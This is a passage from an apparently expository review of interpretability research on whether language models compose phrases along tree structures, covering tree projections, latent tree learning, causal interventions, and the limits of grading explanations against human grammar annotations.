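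Andreas also tested whether networks need this kind of compositionality to handle new cases. In 100 pairs of networks, one network described two objects in a code of its own and the other had to identify them. Codes that fitted the supplied tree with less error lost less accuracy on new objects, but they also tended to work worse overall, partly because a network that always sends the same message has a very small error. One pair's code had an error of 4.30 and earned a reward of 0.61 on new objects. Another pair's code fitted the tree much better, with an error of 2.96, but earned about the same reward, 0.59.

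McCoy, Linzen and colleagues (2018), in *RNNs implicitly implement tensor-product representations*, test several structures instead of one. They approximate a network's vectors with Smolensky's tensor products, which bind each item (the "filler") to a role, and compare six schemes for assigning roles. In the sequence 5, 2, 4, for example, the role of 4 could be "third from the left", "last", both together, or a position in a tree. The simplest scheme gives every item the same role, so the sequence becomes an unordered bag of words.

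They trained recurrent networks in which an encoder reads a sequence of digits into one vector and a decoder writes the sequence out again. To test a scheme for assigning roles to the digits, they replaced the encoder with its tensor-product approximation and checked whether the decoder still produced the right digits. A network that read from left to right got over 99% of sequences right when each digit's role was its position counted from both ends, but only 11% when the position was counted from the right. For a network built to follow a tree, only roles based on tree position worked.

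On real sentences the differences were small. McCoy and colleagues approximated four sentence encoders and measured the error on a scale where random vectors score 1. For InferSent, a recurrent network, the error was 0.16 with tree positions and 0.19 with a bag of words. The gap was larger for the tree-structured sentiment network of Socher and colleagues, at 0.17 and 0.27, as expected, since that network receives a tree. McCoy and colleagues conjecture that the four encoders mostly represent which words are present, plus some incomplete structure.

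A bad fit is harder to interpret. One of the digit networks, which read in both directions, fit none of the six schemes. It might have used a scheme not on the list, or had no consistent way of representing order, since the network itself reproduced only 83% of sequences. The same doubt arises whenever the evaluator has to supply the trees, and it led Murty and colleagues to look for a method that does not need them.

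### Networks that pick their own trees

Some researchers avoided the problem by building networks that choose a tree for each sentence and use it to compute the sentence's vector. These networks are never shown correct trees and learn only which choices lead to better answers.

Williams, Drozdov and Bowman (2017), in *Do latent tree learning models identify meaningful structure in sentences?*, trained two of these networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The more successful one scores every pair of neighbouring vectors, joins the highest-scoring pair, and repeats this until one vector is left. The paper compared it with similar networks that were given trees from a parser, trees kept as balanced as possible, or random trees.

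In the main version, a recurrent layer first read the sentence in both directions, so each word's vector already carried some context when the tree-building began. Another version left this layer out. These are the percentages of correct answers on MultiNLI, a collection of sentence pairs from many kinds of text:

| Source of the trees | Words with context | Words without context |
|---|---|---|
| The network itself | 69.5 | 67.5 |
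| Parser | 68.2 | 67.6 |
| Balanced trees | 68.2 | 66.5 |
| Random trees | 68.0 | 66.2 |

With context, parses were no better than balanced trees and barely better than random ones. An ordinary LSTM without any tree reached 69.1%. On SNLI, an older collection with simpler sentences, the network that chose its own trees got 83.3%, compared with 81.9% for both parses and balanced trees.

Parses did relatively better in the right-hand column, where the words carried no context. They beat balanced trees by about a point and did as well as the network's own choices. Grammar may therefore have helped a little when words could influence one another only through the tree. The differences are small, though, and each figure comes from the best of five runs.

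The network's trees matched human annotations about as poorly as random trees did. Williams and colleagues measured the match with bracketing F1, which combines the share of the network's phrases that are in the annotation with the share of annotated phrases that the network found. On the Penn Treebank, the network scored 19.0, or 22.8 without its context layer, and random trees scored 21.3.

This is a rare case where researchers know a good deal about a trained network's structure, because the network has to combine vectors along the tree it picks. An explanation that reported those trees perfectly would score 19.0 on a benchmark based on the Penn Treebank, slightly lower than randomly drawn trees would.

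The network had not discovered a better grammar. Its trees from different training runs agreed with one another at an F1 of only 49.9, compared with 32.6 for random trees. It joined the first two words of a sentence 77% of the time, which produced units such as "Kings frequently". It also tended to join a negation to whatever word came next, so "not at all" contained the unit "not at". The other network in the study almost always added one word at a time from left to right, much as a network without trees would.

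In *On Tree-Based Neural Sentence Modeling*, Shi, Zhou and colleagues (2018) found the same when they tested five kinds of trees on a wider range of ten tasks, from sorting news articles to translating English into Chinese. Some results are shown below for networks whose word representations included context. Translation and copying are scored with BLEU, which measures overlap with a reference text.

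| Task | Parses | Balanced trees | Right-branching trees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relation between two marked nouns (% correct) | 68.6 | 69.6 | 68.7 |
| Whether one sentence follows from another (% correct) | 82.8 | 82.6 | 82.8 |
| Translation (BLEU) | 22.2 | 22.3 | 23.1 |
| Copying a sentence (BLEU) | 72.9 | 76.0 | 80.4 |

A right-branching tree joins the last two words first and then adds the earlier words one by one, so the first word enters at the top. Shi and colleagues think this explains its success at copying and translation. The network generates its output from left to right, and an early mistake spoils what follows, so giving the first words the shortest path to the final vector helps. Balanced trees give all words paths of similar length, which lets the network learn which words matter.

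These LSTM-based networks are now mainly of historical interest, and the results do not show what structure a transformer learns. But a network can evidently perform well while grouping words in ways no linguist would, so good performance is a weak reason to expect a model to represent the phrases that linguists annotate.

### How tree projections work

Researchers have to infer a tree for a transformer because the model does not select one. Murty and colleagues' method, tree projection, relies on the fact that in any tree-structured computation, the vector for a phrase depends only on the words in it. If a transformer builds "red apples" as a unit, its representation of those two words should be nearly the same whatever surrounds them. Jin and colleagues had required this context independence of an explanation's scores, while tree projection measures how much of it the model's representations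 have.

The procedure for one sentence is:

1. Run the transformer on the sentence. For each run of neighbouring words, called a span, pool the final vectors of its words into one vector.
2. Run it again for each span, but stop the words in the span from drawing on any words outside it. This gives a context-free vector.
3. Measure the distance between the two vectors. This is the span contextual invariance, or SCI, and a low value means that context makes little difference.
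4. Enter the distances for all spans in a table, called a chart.
5. Choose the binary tree whose spans have the lowest total distance.

In symbols, where v is the vector of span p within sentence S, ṽ is its context-free vector and d is the distance:

SCI(S, p) = d(v, ṽ)

The cost of a tree is the sum of this quantity over all its spans, and the cheapest tree is the tree projection.

### A worked example

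Take the sentence "red apples are delicious", with these invented distances:

| Span | Distance |
|---|---|
| red apples | 0.10 |
| apples are | 0.40 |
| are delicious | 0.30 |
| red apples are | 0.35 |
| apples are delicious | 0.30 |

The whole sentence has no outside context, so its distance is zero. Single words occur in every tree and add the same amount to each, so we can leave them out. Four words have five possible binary trees:

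| Tree | Spans | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| [[red apples] [are delicious]] | 0.10 + 0.30 | 0.40 |
| [[[red apples] are] delicious] | 0.10 + 0.35 | 0.45 |
| [red [apples [are delicious]]] | 0.30 + 0.30 | 0.60 |
| [red [[apples are] delicious]] | 0.40 + 0.30 | 0.70 |
|  delicious] | 0.40 + 0.35 | 0.75 |

The first tree is the cheapest. It is also the one that most linguists would draw, with a noun phrase and a verb phrase.

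The tree score measures how much lower the best tree's cost is than the average cost of all possible trees. Here the average is 0.58 and the best tree's cost is 0.40, so the score is 0.58 − 0.40 = 0.18.

A second model might have a distance of 0.25 for "red apples are" but otherwise match the first. The second tree's distance then falls to 0.35, the lowest of any tree. The average falls to 0.54, so the tree score is 0.54 − 0.35 = 0.19. By this measure the second model is at least as treelike as the first. But its tree contains only one of the two annotated phrases, "red apples", and has "red apples are" where the annotation has "are delicious". A benchmark that graded explanations against the annotation would give full marks for describing the first model and half marks for the second, although both descriptions would be equally accurate.

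### What the score guarantees

Murty and colleagues prove a theorem that connects these costs to tree-structured networks. If we choose such a network's trees and weights to imitate the transformer as closely as possible, its total error, summed over the spans in its trees, is at most the total cost of the lowest-cost trees.

The SCI is an upper bound on the best possible tree-structured network's error, because a large enough network could output exactly the context-free vector for every span. Its error on a span would then be the distance between that vector and the span's vector in the sentence, which is the SCI. If the context-free vector is also the best single approximation of the vectors a span has across different sentences, the bound is exact, and the trees with the lowest total SCI are the best ones. Murty and colleagues found this condition to be approximately true on two of their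 three datasets.

Andreas fixes the tree and restricts how parts may combine. Tree projections leave the tree open and don't limit how parts combine, so a "large enough" network can be a lookup table. A low cost therefore shows that the model keeps its representations of phrases stable across contexts, but not that it computes "red apples" from "red" and "apples" in any simple or regular way. The tree also doesn't describe the attention pattern, which may look nothing like a tree even when the cost is low.

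The tree score measures how much the choice of tree matters, so it can rise during training simply because a model starts to rely more on context. If every distance in the example doubled, the score would double from 0.18 to 0.36, even though the model would depend more on context and fit every tree less well. A model that ignored context would fit every tree perfectly but score zero, because the choice of tree would make no difference.

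### What happened in training

Murty and colleagues trained transformers on three tasks: turning English sentences into logical forms (COGS), turning questions about American geography into database queries (GeoQuery), and computing the result of nested operations on lists (M-PCFGSET). The transformers' encoders, which read the input, had two, four or six layers.

The tree score rose during training in seven of the eight encoders, all except the four-layer encoder on GeoQuery. The trees also moved gradually towards the correct ones on COGS and M-PCFGSET, but not on GeoQuery. A supervised probe on the same encoders levelled off early, after 4,000 of the 100,000 training steps on COGS, and so missed most of this change.

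For comparison, Murty and colleagues also scored trees that follow a fixed pattern and ignore the model. These are the bracketing F1 scores at the checkpoint where the projections matched best:

| Trees | COGS | M-PCFGSET | GeoQuery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree projections | 75.6 | 46.5 | 48.0 |
| Right-branching | 75.2 | 58.1 | 69.7 |
| Random | 44.9 | 26.8 | 41.0 |

The projections match the grammar better than random trees do on all three tasks, so the encoders' structure has something in common with the grammar. However, they score only 0.4 points above right-branching trees on COGS and far below them on the other two tasks. The match alone can't show whether the COGS encoder learned the grammar or a tendency to group words towards the end of the sentence.

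A test that does not use annotation gives better evidence that the trees describe the encoders. Murty and colleagues added noise to one word and measured how much another word's vector changed. For six of the eight encoders, the vector changed more when the two words were in the same constituent of the projected tree than when they were equally far apart but in different constituents. With random trees there was no such difference.

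When encoders were trained to fill in masked words instead, their trees did not become more like the annotated trees on either of the two datasets tested. This matters because ordinary language models also learn by predicting words. But the datasets were tiny, with about 24,000 training examples for COGS and 434 for GeoQuery, and a model trained on trillions of words could well behave differently.

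Treelike encoders also generalized better. The researchers trained the four-layer encoder five times on COGS and on GeoQuery. During training, they repeatedly tested it on new combinations of familiar parts. Accuracy on these combinations correlated more strongly with both the tree score and the match with the annotation than with accuracy on ordinary test sentences. The researchers suggest choosing the most treelike checkpoint when several are equally accurate. This would not help on M-PCFGSET, where ordinary accuracy already predicted generalization perfectly. Many things also improve together during training, so a correlation across checkpoints does not show that treelike computation causes better generalization.

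One setting weakens the claim that the method needs no grammar. The researchers let words draw on the whole sentence up to a certain layer, then cut the span off from its surroundings. They chose the layer that gave trees closest to the annotation. The search for trees does not use the annotation, but this choice let the annotation influence the resulting trees. A model with an unusual structure might therefore look more conventional than it is.

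The method also always returns a binary tree, so it would miss one of two overlapping units, such as "look at" and "at the equation". The tree score would not show that one was missing.

### From small encoders to large models

There seems to be no published attempt to apply tree projections to a large language model. The encoders in the study had at most six layers, and each could read the whole input at once. Most current language models read from left to right, so their vectors for "red apples are" cannot depend on "delicious", which comes later. Under the definition of SCI, every span that starts at the beginning of the sentence therefore has a distance of exactly zero. The tree [[[red apples] are] delicious] consists only of such spans and single words, so no other tree can have a lower total distance. Researchers would first have to redefine the measure, because otherwise they would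 get the same left-branching tree for every sentence, whatever the model had learned.

*StructLens* (Sakajo, Hudi and colleagues, 2026) uses a different method that does give trees for large models without assuming a grammar. It links each token (a word or piece of a word) to the earlier token whose vector is closest to its own in a given layer. The researchers then counted how often connected groups of three, four or five tokens were also neighbours in the text. In Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, such groups became more common up to the middle layers and rarer after that. Shuffling the text made them rarer. In OLMo 2 7B, small groups appeared earlier in training than large ones.

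These trees show which vectors are similar, but that doesn't establish that the model composes them. If every token were most similar to the one before it, the tree would be a chain, and Sakajo and colleagues would record the highest possible share of neighbouring groups, even though a chain contains no phrases. *StructLens* therefore suggests that middle layers organize text locally, but it doesn't show that they build meanings from those groups. *Multilinguality of Large Language Models From a Structural Perspective* (2026) uses the same trees to compare layers and models.

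### Predicting a phrase from its parts

Another approach is to keep the annotated phrases but test how a model relates them to their parts. In *Are Representations Built from the Ground Up?*, Emmy Liu and Graham Neubig took 823,000 phrases from the Penn Treebank, split each in two according to its parse tree, and tried to predict the phrase's vector from the vectors of its two parts. They tested BERT, RoBERTa, DeBERTa and GPT-2, all released between 2018 and 2020.

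A simple formula usually worked best. It multiplies each part's vector by a fixed number, adds the results, and adds a constant vector β. For BERT, the formula gives:

"green eggs and ham" ≈ 12 × "green eggs" + 20 × "and ham" + β

The right-hand part tended to get more weight. The predictions were close to the real vectors. But even unrelated phrases have similar vectors in these models, so the researchers also checked that a prediction was closer to its own phrase's vector than to a random phrase's.

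If models composed meaning as people do, the vectors for idioms should be harder to predict than those for literal phrases. Three annotators rated about 1,000 idioms and matching literal phrases from "not compositional" to "fully compositional". Their ratings correlated weakly at best with how predictable the vectors were. The correlation was 0.19 or 0.14 for RoBERTa, which agreed best with people, depending on how the researchers extracted the vector, and close to zero for DeBERTa.

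The annotators also said which part of a phrase contributed more to its meaning. The models' vectors matched their answers between 44% and 53% of the time, about the rate expected by chance. For example, people considered a "noble gas" to be mainly a gas, but RoBERTa's vector for the phrase was closer to "noble".

A regular formula can thus fit a model's vectors well and still divide meaning among the parts in a way people would not recognize. The study also leaves open whether the model divides phrases as the treebank does. To find out, researchers would have to try other ways of splitting the phrase, such as "green eggs and" plus "ham", and see whether the predictions got worse.

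### Pieces of words, compounds and adjectives

More recent studies of this kind use newer models and smaller units. Language models often split words into pieces that mean nothing on their own. Peng, Chai and Søgaard (2025), in *Understanding Subword Compositionality of Large Language Models*, collected 3,432 words that six models can process either whole, such as "limit", or in two pieces, such as "li" and "mit". They combined the vectors of the pieces, rotated the results to align them with whole-word vectors, and checked whether the nearest one belonged to the original word.

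Adding the vectors worked better than multiplying them or taking their difference, but how well it worked depended on the model:

- In Aya Expanse and Gemma 2, the sums matched the whole words well in nearly all layers.
- In Falcon and Qwen 2.5, the match was good at first and fell in the later layers.
- In Llama 3 and Llama 3.1, there was a moderate match in the input vectors, and it vanished almost immediately.

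When Peng and colleagues gave the models both pieces together, the middle layers of the Llama models matched well too. These models apparently build the word only when both pieces are in the input together. The base versions of all six models showed nearly the same patterns as the versions trained to follow instructions, so the differences between models probably arise in pretraining. If models of similar size differ this much in how they build a single word, one annotated structure is unlikely to describe how they all build a sentence.

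Adding the two words' vectors again worked well for compounds such as "bookstore" and "waterfall". *How do Transformer Embeddings Represent Compositions?* (Nagar, Rawal and colleagues, 2025) tested commercial models from Google, Mistral and OpenAI that turn a text into a single vector. For Google's model, the sum had a similarity of 0.85 to the compound's vector, where 1 means they point in the same direction. A trained linear formula reached 0.92. BERT's sums scored 0.89, but random pairs of compounds were also very similar in BERT, so this result is less impressive.

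Nagar and colleagues got almost the same results for invented compounds such as "zoodough". They infer that compositionality comes from the models' architecture rather than their training data. This does not follow, because a trained model can apply what it has learned to new words. Comparing trained models with untrained ones of the same design would be a better test. The models may also have processed "zoodough" as "zoo" and "dough", which would make some similarity unavoidable.

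All this concerns vectors, but a model may have orderly vectors without using them well. Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026), in *Evaluating Adjective-Noun Compositionality in LLMs*, took 12 models from the Llama 2, CodeLlama, Qwen2.5-Coder and Gemma 2 families and tested both how orderly their vectors are and how well they use them. Similar-looking phrases and compounds can support different inferences. A new record is a record, but an alleged thief may not be a thief. A trenchcoat is a coat, but a turncoat is not. A small elephant is an animal but not a small animal.

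Classifiers trained on the models' activations separated valid from invalid inferences better than chance in every family. The models' answers were much less consistent. On the first kind of question, Llama 2 7B scored 78 out of 100 before it was trained to follow instructions and 18 afterwards. Dhar and colleagues conclude that the models have compositional representations but do not reliably turn them into correct answers.

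However, the answers may be a poor measure of what these models can do. On the elephant questions, five of the 12 models scored exactly 33.33, the score a model would get by always giving the same answer if half the inferences were valid. These models may have been unable to handle the question format. Dhar and colleagues also say they did not test whether the models use the information that the classifiers detect.

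### Composed or direct

Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025), in *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, looked for composition in the steps of a model's computation. They used tasks that a person would solve in two steps. To translate the opposite of "bogus" into Spanish, a person would first find "authentic" and then "auténtico". To say when the director of *Cape Fear* was born, they would first think of Martin Scorsese and then of 1942. The prompts contained only example inputs and answers, with no instruction to go through the intermediate step.

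To see whether it did, the researchers used the logit lens, which converts each layer's activations into the words the model would predict if it stopped there. If "authentic" appears in a middle layer before "auténtico" does, the model probably composed the answer in two steps. If no intermediate word appears, it may have gone directly from the question to the answer.

Llama 3 3B composed some answers through an intermediate step and produced others directly. An intermediate word was almost always visible when it translated opposites, and almost never when it gave directors' birth years. Even "add 10, then double" and "add 100, then double" differed in this respect. In 82% of the examples the model solved, the signal for an intermediate step was either very weak or strong. Whether the model composed its answers had little to do with how often it was right.

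Whether the model uses an intermediate step seems to depend on how it arranges its vectors. For some tasks, adding the same vector to any input's representation gives a vector close to the representation of its answer. The better this worked for a task, the less often the model showed an intermediate step (r² = 0.65 across 12 tasks). Four other models, with 3 to 13 billion parameters, gave similar results. Khandelwal and Pavlick suggest that a model treats a relation as basic if it learned a good representation of that relation in training, and composes the rest. The parts it composes from would then depend on its training data and could differ from those a person would name.

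The logit lens can miss an intermediate step that the model stores in another form, so "direct" only means that no step was visible. There is stronger evidence for the composed answers. Khandelwal and Pavlick took activations from a run in which the model translated the opposite of one word into German, and inserted them into a run in which it translated the opposite of another word into Spanish. Suppose the German run was about "philosophical", whose opposite in their data is "practical". If the inserted activations carry "practical", the model should become more likely to predict the Spanish word "práctico", which was not the answer in either run. On average, predictions shifted this way. The effect was weaker in tasks about companies and their products, and in cases where the logit lens had shown no intermediate step.

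An evaluator could write down the expected steps for all these tasks and mark an explanation wrong if it leaves one out. This would be a fair test of an explanation of Llama 3 3B on the Spanish opposites, but on the film directors it could reject an explanation for omitting a step the model never performed.

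## How can faithfulness be tested, and where does human structure still belong?

Khandelwal and Pavlick tested their explanation by using it to predict how a model's output would change when they moved activations from one run into another, and then checking the prediction. They didn't need a treebank to interpret the result. Human grammar can still suggest explanations worth testing this way.

### Deleting the important words

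The simplest test is to remove the words an explanation ranks highest and see how much the model's prediction changes. Suppose a model gives "The plot is thin but the acting is wonderful" a 90% probability of being a positive review, and an explanation ranks "wonderful" first. If the probability falls to 40% without "wonderful" but barely changes without "plot", the explanation passes. Researchers can also keep only the highlighted words and check whether the model still makes the same prediction.

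The main objection to deletion is that it produces text nobody would write. A review like "The plot is thin but the acting is" may never have appeared in the model's training data, so the probability could fall because the sentence breaks off, even if "wonderful" mattered little. Filling the gap with another likely word makes the sentence natural, but the result depends on the new word. Replacing "wonderful" with "awful" will presumably change the prediction more than replacing it with "fine".

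Another remedy is to make incomplete input familiar to the model by training on it. In *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) start with a model like BERT, which learned language by filling in masked words, and include randomly masked texts when they train it for the final task. This works for someone building a model, but retraining a finished model would change the model the researcher wants to explain.

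Deleting a word that matters can also leave the answer unchanged if another word in the text is enough to produce it. Deletion is also little help in finding the order in which a model combines words, because networks that build different units can give identical outputs, as with "not very good". Researchers have to change something inside the network to tell such networks apart.

### Swapping activations between sentences

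An interchange intervention gives part of a network the value it would have had for a different input. Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, use a pair of sentences that makes a good example. After "The key next to the counter", a model should predict "is", and after "The keys next to the counter", it should predict "are". Suppose the hypothesis is that a certain part of the activation at the subject records whether the subject is plural, and that the model uses it to choose the verb. The test has four steps:

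1. Run the model on "The keys next to the counter" and save that part of the activation at "keys".
2. Run the model on "The key next to the counter".
3. During the second run, replace the same part of the activation at "key" with the saved value.
4. See which verb the model predicts.

If the hypothesis is right, the model should now predict "are", even though its input contains "key". If it still predicts "is", that part of the activation does not control the verb in the way the hypothesis requires.

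The same procedure can test how a model groups its inputs. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, discuss a task with two pairs of objects. The answer is "yes" if both pairs match or neither does, and "no" if only one pair matches. A natural hypothesis is that a network first decides whether each pair matches and then compares the two results. Here is a swap that would test it:

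| | First pair | Second pair | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original input | circle, square (different) | star, star (same) | no |
| Other input | moon, moon (same) | heart, sun (different) | no |
| Original input with the result for the second pair swapped in | different | different | yes |

The network outputs "no" for both inputs, but the hypothesis predicts "yes" after the swap. A "yes" would be strong evidence for the hypothesis, because copying the other input's answer would give "no".

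Geiger and colleagues use such swaps to define what it means for a network to carry out an algorithm. Each step of the algorithm must correspond to something in the network, and changing the step must have the same effect as changing its counterpart. They call this causal abstraction. Researchers usually measure it by the share of swaps after which the network and the algorithm give the same answer.

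The corresponding part of the network is seldom a single unit. In a network trained on the matching task, earlier researchers found no set of individual units that corresponded to the two intermediate results, but they did find a match after rotating the activation space. In other words, the results were spread over many units, much like the constituents in Smolensky's vectors. A method called distributed alignment search looks for the right direction automatically. In its simplest form, it changes the original activation b using the activation s from the other input:

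b′ = b + (s·a − b·a)a

Here a is a vector of length 1, and b·a is the position of b along it. Suppose a = (0.6, 0.8), b = (2, 1) and s = (9, 2). The positions of b and s along a are 2 and 7, so the swap adds 5a to b, giving (5, 5). The new activation has the same position along a as s, and its component at right angles to a is the same as b's. The search adjusts a, but not the model's weights, until the swaps produce the outputs that the hypothesis predicts.

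### Grammar as a hypothesis

In *Causal Interventions Reveal Shared Structure Across English Filler-Gap Constructions*, Boguraev, Potts and Mahowald (2025) used this method to test whether filler-gap constructions share an underlying structure, as they do according to many linguistic theories. In "I wonder what the lion ate", "what" stands for the thing eaten, so nothing follows the verb. Linguists call "what" the filler and the empty place after "ate" the gap. "It was the gazelle that the lion ate" is a different construction, known as a cleft, that also has a filler and a gap. There are reasons to doubt that the two share a structure, because questions and clefts each have their own peculiarities.

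The researchers compared seven constructions using minimal pairs like these:

| Construction | With a filler | Without a filler |
|---|---|---|
| Embedded question | "I know who the man liked" → full stop | "I know that the man liked" → "him" |
| Cleft | "It was the boy that the man liked" → full stop | "It was clear that the man liked" → "the boy" |

They searched for a direction that would switch a model's prediction from one continuation to the other. In one experiment, they learned the direction from all but one of the constructions and tested it on the one left out. The direction should still work if the constructions share a mechanism, but if each has its own, it should work no better than on two kinds of control sentences, which tested subject-verb agreement and the difference between verbs such as "ran" and "liked".

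The experiments used three open Pythia models, released in 2023, with 1.4, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters. At every position in single-clause sentences, the directions had significantly larger effects on the held-out constructions than on either control. Results were similar across the three models.

They also varied whether the filler was a person or a thing ("who" or "what"), a distinction called animacy. The standard account of these constructions gives animacy no role in their structure. The regression for the smallest model implies these average effects, on a logarithmic scale where 0 means that the swap made no difference:

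| Sentences tested | Swap at the filler | Swap at the verb |
|---|---|---|
| Constructions used to learn the direction, same animacy | 4.0 | 11.6 |
| Constructions used to learn the direction, different animacy | 1.2 | 7.1 |
| Held-out construction, same animacy | 2.0 | 10.8 |
| Held-out construction, different animacy | 0.5 | 6.8 |

At the verb, the direction worked almost as well on a construction it had not been learned from. At the filler, changing "who" to "what" reduced the effect more than changing the construction did. So something in the models is shared across constructions, but it is partly tied to the kind of filler.

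Another prediction was less well supported. If the models handled every clause the same way, a direction learned from single clauses should also work in sentences with two, such as "I know who the nurse said that the man liked". It worked on the first few words, which look the same in both kinds of sentence, but the effect dropped at "said" and recovered only gradually, becoming clear again by "liked". Boguraev and colleagues conclude that transfer between clauses was not strong.

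They also found that mechanisms from common constructions tended to transfer to rare ones. Relative clauses were an exception. They were the most common construction in a sample of web text, with 504 examples in 16,622 sentences, but their mechanisms transferred poorly. Boguraev and colleagues attribute this to grammatical differences between relative clauses and the rarer constructions. The explanation is reasonable, but with so few constructions it is easy to find a difference that explains an exception after the fact.

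In this study, linguistic theory supplied a testable hypothesis, and the results on animacy and clauses partly contradicted it. If Boguraev and colleagues had instead scored explanations by their match to the standard analysis, they would have penalized an explanation for including the effect of animacy.

### When any algorithm fits

Causal tests have their own weakness because researchers must first decide which part of the network corresponds to which step of the algorithm. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that if this correspondence can be arbitrarily complicated, almost any algorithm fits almost any network that gives the right answers. Their main assumptions are that the network's activations differ for every input and that some activation exists for every output.

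The proof assumes that every input has its own activation. A complex enough mapping can then recover the input from its activation, compute the algorithm's answer after the swap, and produce an activation that makes the network give that answer. The swap succeeds every time, but only because the mapping itself computes the algorithm's answer.

This also happens in practice. One task was to complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the answer is "Juana". The algorithm under test identifies the order of the names, then uses it to choose the answer. With a flexible mapping, the algorithm passed 100% of the swaps on untrained language models with random weights, which could not do the task.

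One reply is to allow only simple mappings. Boguraev and colleagues used a single direction, which leaves little room for computation hidden in the mapping. In the experiment with the names, linear mappings came close to a perfect score only once the model was fully trained, and their success roughly followed the model's own. Sutter, Minder and colleagues find this intuitively encouraging but say they can't justify it formally. A network may also store some information in a form that no linear mapping can find. A second reply is to test the mapping on different material. The flexible mapping did badly when the test sentences contained names absent from training. Running the same test on a model with random weights also helps, since a mapping that succeeds there isn't evidence of anything the model learned.

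### Features that the model does not use

A year later, Sutter, Yao and colleagues showed that simple mappings can mislead too. They tried to find a rule that English does not have, in which the gender of a singular subject decides the number of the verb, so that "The man next to the counter" takes "is" and "The woman next to the counter" takes "are".

Suppose an activation contains two numbers. The first records gender and has no effect on the output. The second controls the verb, with "are" for positive values and "is" for negative ones. "Man" is (−1, −0.5) and "woman" is (1, −0.5), so the model correctly predicts "is" for both. If a researcher replaces the value for "man" along the diagonal, which weights both numbers equally, with the value for "woman", the activation becomes (0, 0.5) and the model predicts "are". The swap makes gender appear to control the verb, but only because the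 researcher chose a direction that combines the two numbers.

In Pythia 1B, Sutter, Yao and colleagues found such a feature using a mapping only slightly more flexible than a rotation. Rotations alone had some effect but were less consistent. The researchers call these features parasitic and found a less obvious example in arithmetic. To add 27 and 64, people carry a one from the units to the tens. A swap in Llama 3.1 8B could apparently remove the carried one, changing the answer from 91 to 81. But when the researchers deleted the two dimensions the swap relied on, the model still got 98.8% of additions right, compared with 99.1% before. It could evidently add without those dimensions, although models can sometimes compensate for a deleted part.

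Deleting a feature is therefore a useful second test. It also helps to check where the activations lie before any swap. For ordinary agreement, the activations for singular and plural subjects already lay in the regions that produce "is" and "are", respectively. For the false gender rule, all the activations lay in the region for "is", and only the swap moved them out.

Boguraev and Mahowald wrote both papers, and the later one gives some reason for caution about the earlier. A direction might link the presence of a filler to the prediction of a full stop even if the model doesn't normally use that link. The control sentences would not reveal this, because neither kind of control compares a sentence with a filler to one without. The concern is less serious than with gender, since a model that handles these sentences correctly must connect fillers with gaps somehow, but it may not do so along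 this direction.

### Several explanations for one network

Even when a mapping is sound, it may not be the only one. Méloux and colleagues trained a network with two hidden layers of three units each to compute XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. XOR can be computed as "A or B, but not both" or as "A without B, or B without A", and these have different intermediate steps. Méloux and colleagues tried only two candidate algorithms on this network. Both passed every swap, and there were 159 ways to match them to the network's units. When they started from parts of the network instead, they found 85 that computed XOR on their own, with an average of about 536 consistent interpretations each.

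Some of their suggestions accept this result. If the purpose is to predict or control a model, several explanations may work equally well, and there is no need to choose one. Someone who wants to know how the model actually combines its inputs could require more of an explanation, for example that it also account for the parts of the network it leaves out. Simplicity did not single out one explanation in their experiments.

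These networks were tiny, and most of their capacity was spare. Training one network on several logical functions at once reduced the number of explanations, up to about four functions. A language model uses the same units for many tasks, which might reduce the number further. But larger networks also had more explanations, so we can't assume that the problem disappears with scale.

When an explanation of how a model composes a sentence passes a swap test, one attempt to refute it has failed. The most useful swaps are those for which rival explanations predict different outputs. If two trees predict the same output after every swap researchers have tried, the tests so far give no reason to score either tree higher.

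### What readers assume

The best general argument for paying attention to human structure is that a reader may misunderstand an explanation even when causal tests show it is accurate. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that people attribute reasons to models, much as they do to other people. Someone who sees a few highlighted words in a review may assume that the model summarized the text before judging it, or that it picked out evidence for a decision it had already made.

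They studied models with two components, a selector that chooses some words and a predictor that sees only those. The chosen words serve as the explanation, which is faithful by the usual standard because the predictor has no other input. One review they invented reads, "Interesting movie about the history of Iran, only disappointed that it's so short." The selector might decide on "negative" because it associates "Iran" with negative reviews, then pass only "disappointed" to the predictor. A reader would conclude that the model had misjudged a mild complaint.

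The positions of the chosen words could also encode the selector's decision. To test this, Jacovi and Goldberg trained another network to predict a model's decision from the positions alone. On news articles with four topics, it was right 35% to 42% of the time, depending on the model, compared with 25% by chance. They claim only that nothing prevented the predictors from using this information, not that they used it.

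Jacovi and Goldberg argue against making explanations look more like human ones, because a person would highlight "disappointed", and that word hides the real reason. They consider it an ethical problem to design explanations that persuade. They want an explanation to convey information in the way its readers assume it does. They propose letting the model decide from the full text, then selecting words and checking that these words alone lead to the same decision. Readers can then correctly take the highlighted words as evidence for the decision, though perhaps not all of the evidence.

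The same applies to trees. Most readers who see brackets around "very good" will assume that the model builds a unit from these words and then uses it. If the brackets mean only that the two words interact strongly, the drawing should be labeled to make that clear or use different notation. Human conventions are therefore useful for predicting how readers will interpret an explanation, even when they describe the model's behavior poorly.

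### Questions that human grammar can answer

Some research questions are about human grammar. Boguraev and colleagues asked whether language models handle fillers and gaps as linguists say English does, which can't be answered without the linguists' analysis. Comparison with a treebank is equally appropriate for finding out whether a model parses sentences as annotators do. But these comparisons score the model, and they can score an explanation method only if other evidence has established what the model does.

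Some tasks also determine which words a model must use. If a model predicts "is" after "The key next to the counter" and "are" after "The keys next to the counter", the subject must have caused the difference, because nothing else changed. We can tell without a parser that an explanation giving the subject no role is wrong. In the sentence about the mango, a model that answers "Juana" when Kristi gives it away and "Kristi" when Juana does must likewise use the giver's name. As with the bracket languages, though, we can't tell from correct answers which intermediate units the model builds, so an evaluator can require an explanation to mention the subject but can't require it to include a verb phrase.

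### New words for a model's concepts

Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) argue against using human categories in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*. They assume that people and machines divide up the world differently, and they worry that familiar labels hide this. For example, researchers named a unit in a language model the "sentiment neuron" because it tracked whether a text was positive or negative. Hewitt and colleagues would prefer a new word, as a reminder that what the unit tracks probably differs from what people mean by sentiment.

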